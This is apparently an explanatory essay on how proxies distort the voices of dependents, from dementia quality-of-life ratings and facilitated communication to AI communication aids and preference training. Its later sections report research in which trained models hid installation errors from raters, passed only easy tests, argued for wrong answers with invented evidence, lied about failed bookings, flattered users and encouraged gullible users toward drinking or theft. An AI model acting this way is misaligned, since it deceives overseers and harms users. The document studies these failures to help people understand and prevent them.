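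A husband who does this deserves sympathy, since he doesn't want to lose his wife. But families can give prolonging life more priority than patients do. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 37% of patients and 52% of family members gave priority to prolonging life, while 88% of patients and 65% of family members gave priority to independence in daily activities.

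### Rating someone else's quality of life

Care homes and researchers ask every day how well people with dementia are living, and carers usually give a gloomier answer than the people themselves. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which carers and the people they cared for had filled in the same questionnaire. When carers gave their own opinion, they rated the person's quality of life about half a standard deviation lower than the person did. When researchers told them to answer as the person would, the gap was half as large.

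One of those studies gave both instructions to the same carers, using a scale from 13 to 52. People with dementia rated themselves 34.7 on average. Their carers' ratings averaged 32.1 when they answered as the person would, and 29.5 when they gave their own view. So some carers apparently know that the person sees their own life more positively than the carer does, and will say so if asked to answer as that person would.

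In *Factors Associated with Self and Informant Ratings of the Quality of Life* (2010), Beer, Flicker and colleagues studied 351 care home residents with dementia in Perth, Australia. About two thirds of them could rate their own lives. On a scale with a maximum of 60, staff rated these residents 7.8 points lower than the residents rated themselves, and relatives rated them 7.2 points lower. The table shows how much the average rating differed between residents with and without each problem. Bold figures are statistically significant.

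| Resident's problem | Resident's own rating | Staff rating | Relative's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says she is in pain | **−3.5** | +0.1 | **+4.6** |
| Records show restraint | **−3.9** | −2.5 | **−3.4** |
| Fell in the last month | **−2.3** | **−5.2** | **−4.2** |
| Agitation and similar symptoms | −1.5 | **−5.4** | **−3.7** |
| Severe cognitive impairment | −1.3 | **−3.2** | **−4.5** |

Residents in pain rated their own quality of life lower, but staff rated it no lower than other residents'. Relatives rated it higher, perhaps because a resident who can describe her pain also seems more alert. Staff ratings fell most for agitated residents, who are hard to look after. Agitated residents rated their own quality of life only slightly lower than other residents did, though the link between agitation and lower self-ratings was statistically significant when Beer and colleagues used the full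 range of symptom scores and adjusted for pain and restraint.

Trained researchers could see signs of pain in some residents. Those residents also gave themselves low ratings, but staff ratings again hardly changed. Perhaps staff could see the pain too but didn't count it, or didn't connect it with quality of life.

Carers' own troubles also affect what they report. Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)*, compared quality-of-life ratings for 1,330 people in eight European countries. The more burdened a relative felt, the further the relative's rating tended to fall below the person's own. *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients* found that carers' ratings of the patient correlated with the carers' own scores on a depression scale.

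Professional carers in Römhild and colleagues' study came within one point of residents' ratings on average, while relatives caring for someone at home were 4.7 points lower. But for any one resident, a professional's rating could easily be 13 points too low or 11 too high, on a scale that spans 39 points. Staff and relatives don't agree with each other much either. *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of only 0.35 between their ratings of the same residents in English care homes.

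A carer can disagree with a resident without being wrong. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with their peers, while carers compared them with how they used to be. A woman may be content with a life that would have appalled her ten years earlier, while her daughter still compares her with the person she was then. The daughter's view is worth recording as her own, but not as a substitute for her mother's.

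### When people can no longer answer for themselves

At some point a person with dementia can't understand the questions. Researchers often measure severity with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory, attention and language on which lower scores mean greater impairment. Lay, Crocker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring older people’s understanding of the QOL-ACC*, asked 44 Australian care home residents to think aloud while filling in a six-question form about their quality of life. This let the researchers see whether a resident had understood each question or ticked a box for an unrelated reason.

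The four residents who clearly couldn't manage the form all had MMSE scores below 20. Lay and colleagues concluded that residents scoring above 17 can complete it reliably. The evidence for that cut-off is weak, because only six participants had moderate impairment and the researchers had excluded anyone with a score of 10 or less. Residents with no impairment also made mistakes, such as reporting how often they used a walking frame when asked how well they could get around.

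Other evidence suggests that it is worth asking people who score well below that. A quarter of the residents who rated themselves in Beer and colleagues' study scored 12 or lower. Across the whole group, residents who were in pain or restrained gave lower ratings, as one would expect if the answers were meaningful. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because Beer and colleagues didn't ask the same residents again to see if their answers were stable.

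The gap between carers' ratings and those of the people they care for also seems to grow as dementia gets worse. In Engel and colleagues' analysis, it rose from 0.4 standard deviations in mild dementia to 1.3 in severe dementia, though the last figure comes from only four comparisons. Römhild and colleagues found no such link after allowing for other factors. If the link is real, proxies would be furthest from the person's own account just when carers most need to rely on them. But the person's own answers may also become less reliable, and comparing the two ratings can't show which one accounts for the wider gap.

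### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, arm or shoulder of a disabled person who types or points to letters. A relative who predicts a patient's wishes speaks in his own name, but practitioners of facilitated communication treat the words as the disabled person's own. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s, and Douglas Biklen introduced it to the United States around 1990. People whom doctors had considered severely intellectually disabled appeared to write fluent sentences.

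Courts and families acted on messages typed through facilitated communication, so it mattered a great deal who was writing them. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes a girl who used the method to ask to leave her institution and go to school, which a court allowed. In several American cases, the messages accused people of sexual abuse.

Watching couldn't settle the question, because the typist's finger touches the keys whether or not the helper is steering it. In 1993 Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz published an experiment that could. They asked 12 people with autism to type the names of pictures under three conditions:

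1. The typist saw a picture, and the helper supported the typing without knowing what the picture was.
2. The typist saw a picture and typed without help.
3. The typist and the helper each saw a picture at the same time. Sometimes the two pictures were the same and sometimes they were different.

Suppose the typist sees a cup and the helper sees a shoe. The typed word should be "cup" if the typist is the author and "shoe" if the helper is, even if the helper sincerely believes she is only steadying an arm. When both see a cup, the word "cup" doesn't show who wrote it. Most ordinary conversation has the same problem, because the helper usually knows what the conversation is about.

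The typists couldn't name the pictures without a helper who knew the answer. When the typist and helper saw different pictures, every correct label was for the helper's picture. The helpers were choosing the words without realising it. At least nine other controlled studies in the 1990s also found that typists failed when the helper lacked the information. Some researchers used screens or earphones, and others told the typist something while the helper was away.

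### What defenders of the method say

Defenders of facilitated communication have argued that tests make people anxious, and that naming a picture on demand is hard for someone who has trouble finding words. Both may be true, and they could explain why a typist who saw a cup typed nothing, or typed "plate". But neither explains how she could type "shoe", the name of a picture she hadn't seen.

*Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* points out that the original aim was to withdraw the physical support as the typist improved. A person who comes to type with nobody touching or cueing her can show that the words are her own. But this is little evidence of who wrote the messages she and her helper produced earlier, and no evidence about people who never reach that stage.

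*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues from the style of facilitated writing that typists contribute something of their own. They may well do so, but a typist could influence a message's style while the helper supplied its content, and a court or doctor would act on the content.

The most interesting newer evidence concerns a related method, in which an assistant holds up a letter board and the user points without anyone touching her arm. In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) used head-mounted cameras to record where nine nonspeaking autistic people looked. The participants pointed to about one letter per second, rarely misspelled words, and looked at most letters about half a second before pointing to them. Their pauses also resembled those of fluent typists who aren't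 autistic.

These results count against the idea that the assistant moved the board under a passive finger. The speed also makes it hard to imagine someone consciously signalling each letter. But a user could look at the right letter early because she had composed the answer or because she had learned to read small cues from the assistant, and eye-tracking alone can't distinguish these explanations. Jaswal and colleagues didn't include a condition in which only the user knew the answer. Adding one would be easy, and a few correct answers would be stronger evidence that the user composed them than any amount of eye-tracking.

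Critics who wrongly dismiss a user's words silence someone who has finally found a way to speak. But if supporters wrongly accept the words as hers, a helper speaks in her place, perhaps for life, and nobody looks for a method that would let her speak for herself.

### Splitting the information

The picture experiment works for any arrangement in which one party speaks or acts for another. The experimenter gives the dependent and the observer different information, then checks whose information the output matches. The experimenter doesn't have to judge anyone's sincerity or know how the influence works.

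In the stroke study, nearly every patient wanted the drug, so a relative's "yes" doesn't show whether the relative was reporting the patient's view or their own. The same problem arises when a helper and a typist have seen the same picture, because the typed answer could have come from either of them. Hammami and colleagues' rankings are more informative because relatives often disagreed with patients, so a prediction could resemble the patient's view or the relative's own.

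The test also needs a task that the dependent could manage if nobody interfered. If a typist can't name a cup by any means, her failure to type "cup" shows little about the method. Even then, a few wrong answers that match the helper's picture are revealing. With ten possible pictures, words unrelated to what the helper saw would match the helper's picture five times in a row about once in 100,000 attempts.

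The result applies only to the people and the kind of message that the experimenter tested. A typist who fails with one helper might succeed with another, and a man who knows what his wife likes for breakfast may have little idea whether she would want a ventilator. This is a reason to repeat the test with each new pair when the messages may decide something as important as where somebody lives, since one session takes an afternoon.

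### AI aids that finish the sentence

Some communication aids use a language model, an AI system that generates text, to expand a few typed words into a full sentence. This can greatly help someone who types with one finger or with her eyes, because the conversation moves on while she is still spelling. But the model may add things she didn't mean.

Suppose she types "window cold". The aid might offer "Could you close the window? I'm cold", "I'd like some cold air from the window", "The window feels cold" and "It's too cold to sit by the window". Her choice among the four gives at most two bits of information, as much as answering two yes-or-no questions. The model supplies the rest of the wording. She may be happy with that, as people are when a secretary drafts a letter for them.

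Problems arise when none of the four suggested sentences is right. If she needs two seconds per letter, spelling out a 40-letter sentence takes her 80 seconds, while accepting the closest suggestion takes two. She may accept it because correcting it is too much trouble. A company that counted accepted suggestions would then overestimate how well its aid expresses what she means. An animal's choice between two dens has the same weakness, since both dens may be poor.

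Unlike the typists in the picture experiment, she typed the first words without help, so anyone can compare them with the finished sentence and see what the model added. The comparison doesn't show whether she minds the additions, so a researcher would have to ask her, preferably some time after she has sent the message. The researcher could show her a mix of messages she had spelled out in full, messages the aid had expanded from her words, and messages it had expanded from a stranger's words, and ask her which ones sounded like her. If she chose the stranger's messages as often as her own expanded ones, the aid would be making its users sound much the same.

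A researcher could also give the user and the aid different information. The user watches a short film in which a dog steals a cake, while the aid receives a note that the film is about a birthday party. She types "dog cake", and the aid suggests "The dog had a lovely birthday cake". If she sends that, her message reflects the aid's information instead of hers. The researcher could then add a button that replaces all the suggestions with new ones. If the birthday party disappeared from her messages, she had known the sentence was wrong and had sent it because correcting it took too long.

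## How training on ratings favours the rater

The woman who typed "window cold" could at least refuse the sentence the aid offered her. She probably had no such chance during preference training, when other people's ratings shaped the aid's language model.

### From two answers to a trained assistant

Suppose a company is building a maths tutor for young children. It starts with prompts, such as a seven-year-old's request for help with 42 − 17. Adults may write these prompts in the words they imagine a child would use, so even this first stage can leave out actual children.

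The model then produces two answers that both explain how to borrow a ten. One then asks the girl to try another sum, while the other calls her a superstar and ends the lesson. An adult rater reads both and picks the better one. She has to guess what each answer would do for a child, and she may rely on her own taste, as relatives did when they predicted patients' wishes.

Next, the company uses thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the usual method, which relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula gives the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B:

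P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If A and B score the same, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 1.39 points more, it is 80%. The company adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices the raters made. The formula has no term for the child, so if she would have learned more from the other answer, that affects the score only if it affected a rater's choice.

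Finally, the company trains the assistant to raise its score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training maximises the average of

r − β log(π/π₀)

where π is the probability that the assistant now gives to its answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, training turns a moderate preference among raters into a near-certainty. Suppose the original model gave the two answers equally often, and 80% of raters preferred the one with the superstar. At the best possible value of that average, the assistant would give the superstar answer four times as often as the other if β were 1, and about a million times as often if β were 0.1. One rater in five thought the girl should try another sum, but their view would have almost no effect on the lesson she gets.

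Developers can also use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. This method still leaves out the child because it uses the same choices.

### Written rubrics and model graders

Companies no longer rely only on people choosing between answers. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) traces how developers added feedback from AI models, then automatic checks for tasks where a program can verify the answer, and then rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a written list of criteria. A language model, called a model grader, checks an answer against each criterion, and the results become the reward.

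*Autorubric* (2026) describes a demonstration with 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had prepared. Grading for the whole training run cost about $12, so a company can grade far more answers this way than it could pay people to read. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), graders with rubrics similarly supplied the reward for training two small models on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

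A rubric can make ratings take account of the child by including criteria that a hurried rater might never think of, such as "Does the tutor check that the child has understood?" Some companies also write broader standards. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and states that it plays a crucial role in training them. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with those values. Such a document can protect people who will never rate an answer, if its writers think of them.

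But somebody has to choose the criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists several methods that extract rubrics from comparisons between pairs of answers. If adults made the comparisons, the rubric will record adults' preferences. The grader also still works from the conversation, so it may tick "checks understanding" because the tutor asked "Do you understand?" and the girl typed "yes".

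### What the rater can't see

This problem is older than today's chatbots. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but raters thought it was holding the ball and gave it a good rating.

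Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a mathematical theory of this kind of mistake. It uses four quantities:

- The events, s, are everything that happens, including what the rater doesn't see. Their true value is the return, G(s).
- The observation, O(s), is what the rater sees of those events.
- The belief, B(s′ | o), is the probability that the rater gives to each possible course of events s′ after observing o.
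- The inferred return, G_obs(s), is the value that the rater expects, given her belief. It is the sum of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′) over every course of events s′ that she thinks possible.

If the inferred return is higher than the true one, the difference is the rater's overestimation error, and if it is lower, the difference is her underestimation error. Each policy, meaning the assistant's rule for what to do, has an average of each error over everything that might happen.

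Lang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, the best policy under preference training is the one with the highest average inferred return, whereas the company wanted the highest average true return. Training therefore selects the policy whose results look best to someone with the rater's view and beliefs. The same holds for direct preference optimisation.

The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that her choices between answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to her estimates. Real raters are less consistent, but Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

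The theory assumes, in the rater's favour, that her own values define what is good. It therefore describes an adult who wants the best for the child but can't see how the child is doing. An adult who wants something else, such as a quiet evening, would introduce a further error that the theory leaves out.

### Hidden errors and long logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that needs them. It earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 if it tries to install CUDA and fails. The assistant can add a short instruction to its command that discards any error message. If the installation then fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. The assistant loses another point for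 hiding a failure this way, because the rater would object if she knew.

Suppose CUDA has a 50% chance of installing. An honest attempt is worth 3.5 points on average, and an attempt that hides errors is worth 3. But a rater who sees a log that mentions only the drivers has to guess whether it hides a failure. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, she gives the log −2, whereas she gives an open failure −4. Her average rating for the policy of hiding errors is therefore 4.5, so training selects that policy.

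This is deceptive inflation because, compared with the best policy, the learned policy makes the rater overestimate its performance more on average and also looks better to her. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything.

With these numbers, even a fairly suspicious rater gives a higher rating when errors are hidden, because a possible failure seems better than a certain one. This changes only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83%.

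Extreme suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the assistant should stop after the drivers and collect 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values that honest result at −4.4. She values an open attempt at CUDA at −2.5, its true value, because she can see what happened. Training therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail.

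Lang and colleagues describe a problem they call overjustification, in which the learned policy delivers less real value than the best policy, but the rater underestimates that value by less. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

Their other example involves long logs. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and may go on to install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. By default, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. The assistant can ask for a verbose log, which proves that NumPy is there but annoys the rater with pages of text. NumPy is worth 5 points and a failed attempt costs 1. If the chance of success is 50% and a verbose log of a success costs 1 point, the policies compare as follows:

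| Policy | True value | Value to a rater who thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Value to a rater who thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The sceptical rater gets NumPy along with pages of text she didn't want, while the trusting rater doesn't get NumPy because the assistant can rely on her to assume it is there.

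A general theorem connects these cases. If the policy that looks best to the rater isn't truly best, and it looks better than a policy that is, then it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents on the two examples, and the agents' behaviour changed almost exactly where the formulas predicted.

### A tutor whose lessons adults rate

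The same arithmetic applies to the maths tutor. Suppose its explanation of borrowing works for 60% of children, and it can finish the lesson in one of three ways:

- It can send the child off to try another sum on paper. This is worth 10 points to a child who has understood and 4 to one who hasn't, because she discovers that she is stuck and can ask her teacher.
- It can praise her and stop. This is also worth 10 to a child who has understood, but nothing to one who hasn't, because she goes on thinking that she has.
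- It can make her type out every step of another sum. This does as much good as the paper, minus 2 points because typing is slow and tiring at seven.

Adults rate the transcripts. Typed steps show them whether the child has understood, but the other two endings don't. A trusting rater assumes, correctly, that 60% of the children with paper have understood. But when a child leaves the lesson with a cheerful "I get it!", this rater is 90% sure she does. A suspicious rater puts the chance at 20% in both cases.

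| How the lesson ends | Real value to the child | Trusting rater's estimate | Suspicious rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another sum on paper | **7.6** | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Praise | 6 | **9** | 2 |
| Typing out the steps | 5.6 | 5.6 | **5.6** |

Bold marks the highest value in each column. Both adults want the children to learn, but training on their ratings produces a worse tutor than the children could have had. The trusting rater's tutor praises everyone, including the 40% who are still confused. The suspicious rater's tutor makes seven-year-olds type out their working so an adult can see it.

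The typing is overjustification, since the rater no longer underestimates anyone but the children lose 2 points. The praise is deceptive inflation, because it raises the rater's average overestimate from 1.4 points to 3.6. The praise also meets the definition of overjustification, because a rater who gives every cheerful child a 9 scores those who did understand more accurately.

In the earlier example of a carer with ten hours to divide, the dependent's loss depended on how much hidden care the observer could detect. In training on ratings, the loss also depends on what the rater assumes about the part she can't see.

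### When the gap closes

If the rater sees everything that matters, her choices are enough to identify the best policy, even if she misses other details. For example, a rater who can't tell whether a child used a pencil or a pen will still value the lesson correctly, because the choice doesn't affect its value.

Correct beliefs can also be enough for training to select the paper. A rater who knew that 60% of the children had understood, regardless of how the lesson ended, would value praise at 6 and paper at 7.6. Lang and colleagues show more generally that the gap disappears if the rater knows exactly what policy the assistant follows and reasons perfectly about its results, though they consider this unrealistic.

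Judging what a cheerful ending shows is especially hard during training, because the tutor's behaviour keeps changing. Suppose the tutor at first praises only children who have just solved another sum, and 90% of them understand the material. A rater who takes a cheerful ending as a sign of understanding is usually right. But her good ratings train the tutor to praise everyone, and then only 60% of the children it praises have understood. A natural-looking zoo enclosure would become a less reliable sign of good care in the same way if zoos redecorated their worst enclosures to look natural.

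The company could instead show the rater how the child did later, for example by attaching the child's result on a school test the following week to each transcript. A cheerful ending would then no longer mislead the rater. The result should come from an independent record, since a tutor that sets and marks its own test could make it easy.

Liang and colleagues proved a version of this. If the rater sees N steps of what happens after the conversation, the part she misses can shift her comparison of two answers by at most γ^(N+1) × D/(1 − γ). D is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. If γ is 0.9, the limit falls from 9D when the rater sees none of the later steps to about 0.05D when she sees 50.

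Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to collect ratings, so Liang and colleagues use a model to simulate what happens next. In a study with 200 people making simulated purchases, those who used a chatbot trained this way regretted fewer of their decisions. The simulator may be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her.

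That argument is weaker for a tutor. The model can simulate a purchase using only what the shopper bought and whether it meets her needs. A tutor affects a child through the conversation itself, so the simulator would need the conversation as input, and a cheerful ending could mislead it just as it misleads the trusting rater. The shoppers were also rating their own purchases and, as with flattery, hindsight helps less when someone else does the rating.

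### Correcting for what raters believe

A company could also leave the raters as they are and interpret their ratings differently. If the developers of the robot hand had known that a rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they could have treated her approval as approval of grasping rather than of what the hand actually did.

Lang and Forré worked out when this is possible. They describe a rater's belief as a list of features, each with a strength. They assume that her rating is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much she likes the feature. In one of their examples, a child, Alice, rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings are −3, 1, 0 and 4. With four ratings and four unknowns, there is a single solution. Alice likes non-linear stories (+2) and scary ones (+1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and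 rule-breaking (−2). The developers can now predict how much she will like a story she hasn't heard.

Alice is both the rater and the child the stories are for. If her mother had rated them, the same equations would have recovered her mother's taste in children's stories, and moral lessons might have scored higher. So the method can correct for what a rater fails to see, but it still recovers the rater's values.

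It can also fail if the ratings never cover something that matters. In another example, someone rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Her ratings would be the same whether she hated security flaws or loved them, so a developer could infer a reward that favours flaws. Adding a piece of code with a flaw she does notice solves the problem, even though she still misses the first one. For the tutor, this suggests including some lessons in which a child's confusion is obvious, so that the adults' ratings reflect how much they mind it.

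All this requires the developers to know what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tested the approach in four simulated cases where they knew the rater's beliefs. Accounting for those beliefs produced the best policy in three cases, while ordinary training produced it in none. In the fourth, which involved hidden error messages, the ratings didn't contain enough information to rule out a reward that favours hiding. They also proved that, when the ratings contain enough information, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

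Nobody has a complete list of the features that a real rater cares about. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models instead, but this is still only a proposal.

### Why a consistent grader can miss the child

Unlike people, model graders can read thousands of lines of log without getting bored. A grader that also read the assistant's commands would detect the instruction that discards errors. Model graders can also be more consistent than human raters, but consistency is weaker evidence of good grading than it might seem.

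Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, compared human and model evaluators using reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10. The data included about 27,800 reviews by people and as many by each of two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70b. For people and for each model, they looked for the rule that best predicted the overall rating from the three scores, requiring only that a higher score never lower the rating. The remaining error shows how inconsistently each group of reviewers turns scores into ratings. They also measured how far each model's rule was from the human one.

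| Evaluators | Remaining error (points squared) | Distance from the human rule (points squared) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 1.14 | 5.16 |
| People | 1.25 | – |

Llama was slightly more consistent than the people, but its rule typically differed from theirs by more than two points out of ten. GPT-4o was much more consistent, and its rule typically differed from theirs by about one point. The comparison favours the models, because each is a single evaluator, while the human reviewers are a crowd who disagree about what matters. Both models date from 2024, and Kitch and Shah present the results as a case study too limited for firm conclusions.

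A model could do perfectly on both measures and still rate work wrongly. The analysis takes the three scores as given, so if a reviewer mistakes a flawed proof for a sound one, a consistent rule carries the mistake into the overall rating. Closeness to the human rule shows only that a model weighs the criteria as other reviewers do. A grader for the maths tutor could weigh the criteria as adult raters do and still share their mistake about cheerful children.

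Some measures of reliability don't involve people. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking whether a grader measures anything consistently before comparing it with human judgements. One measure estimates how much of the variation in the grader's scores reflects real differences between answers, and the paper treats 0.7 or more as acceptable. This is a sensible first step because an erratic grader isn't useful, but a grader that consistently preferred the more cheerful of two lessons could still pass.

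Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a grader can be consistent and still useless, like a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested seven model graders on judging whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. When an edit changed only the wording, the graders kept the same verdict 94.5% of the time, as they should. But they changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time after edits that made a claim stronger or broader, which human annotators had confirmed should change it.

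A grader may have this weakness even when it agrees closely with human labels. Chen and colleagues found that a program that read only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets that developers use to check graders. A grader can therefore agree with many of the labels without judging what they are supposed to measure.

A company could edit the tutor's transcripts in the same way. Suppose a girl finishes a lesson by working out that 52 − 18 is 34. The company changes her answer to 46, the result of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, and leaves the rest of the lesson as it was. If the grader's score hardly changes, the score depends little on whether she can subtract. If the score drops sharply, the grader is using the evidence in the conversation, though it still can't tell whether she will remember how to borrow a ten next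 week.

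## Experiments on models trained to win approval

Lang and colleagues' theory predicts that training on ratings favours answers that look good to the rater, whether or not they are. To test this on real language models, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer but a hurried rater may not.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already settled which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, and about 34 tests checked whether it worked.

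The models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, were small even at the time. For the questions, the researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched people check programs and found that the checkers wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. The programming model therefore earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests in the set.

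Then 35 experienced readers judged answers in three minutes each, and 10 students who knew Python judged programs in 10 minutes each. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
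| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. In the first, readers ended up wrong more often than chance. This is close to what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because people's overestimates grew along with their approval.

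The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't getting lazy. But those programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which were the kind the model had learned to pass. One faulty program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find. On the questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

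Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models did become more correct, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from training itself.

The programming reward can fairly be criticized for copying a weakness the researchers had already seen in their evaluators. The results were similar, though, with the Chatbot Arena votes, which nobody designed to mislead anyone. The time limits probably matter more. A reader with an hour would presumably catch more errors than one with three minutes, though Wen and colleagues point out that people who rate answers online may spend only a minute.

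The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs by reading the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

### Users who are easily swayed

The evaluators in that study did not need the programs they judged. If observers like these are unreliable, a company might prefer to collect ratings from the people it serves.

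In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users asked for political opinions, some asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, and some talked about their problems as if to a therapist. Others wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had.

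Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It encouraged simulated users who wanted to use drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement.

Real people often value advice they don't want to hear, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most gave sensible ratings, and as few as 2% were easily swayed. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the easily swayed users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It could use background information in the conversation to tell the two groups apart. That information described the easily swayed users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when the description left this out.

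A small example explains why the size of the minority matters so little. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to start drinking again, and give a thumbs-up at these rates:

| The chatbot's answer | Easily swayed users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages drinking | 90% | 10% |
| Advises against it | 30% | 70% |

If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, encouraging people to drink raises approval only when more than half of them are easily swayed. If it can tell the two groups apart, encouraging the easily swayed users raises approval however few of them there are. With 2% of users easily swayed, overall approval would rise from 69.2% to 70.4%, which a company might take for a modest improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with an easily swayed user.

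Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were easily swayed, the trained model scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but didn't reduce the harm much, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

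In one contrary result, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm with conversations of up to 10 turns compared with one or two. Some researchers expect manipulation to get worse when training rewards a model for how a long conversation turns out. Williams and colleagues attribute their result to unstable training, so the question remains open.

The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to sway, so the experiment can't show how many real people rate chatbots that way or how clearly they reveal it. It does show what training on such ratings can do if they exist. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't specific to one model.

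These experiments suggest a risk in the obvious remedy of letting dependents rate the assistant themselves. If a lonely man with early dementia had his own thumbs-up button, his ratings might teach the assistant to tell him whatever keeps him pleased. Paid raters have one advantage over him. The model usually can't tell which of them will judge an answer, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but not tricks tailored to one person.

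### Flattery that users rate highly

Something similar soon happened outside the laboratory, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

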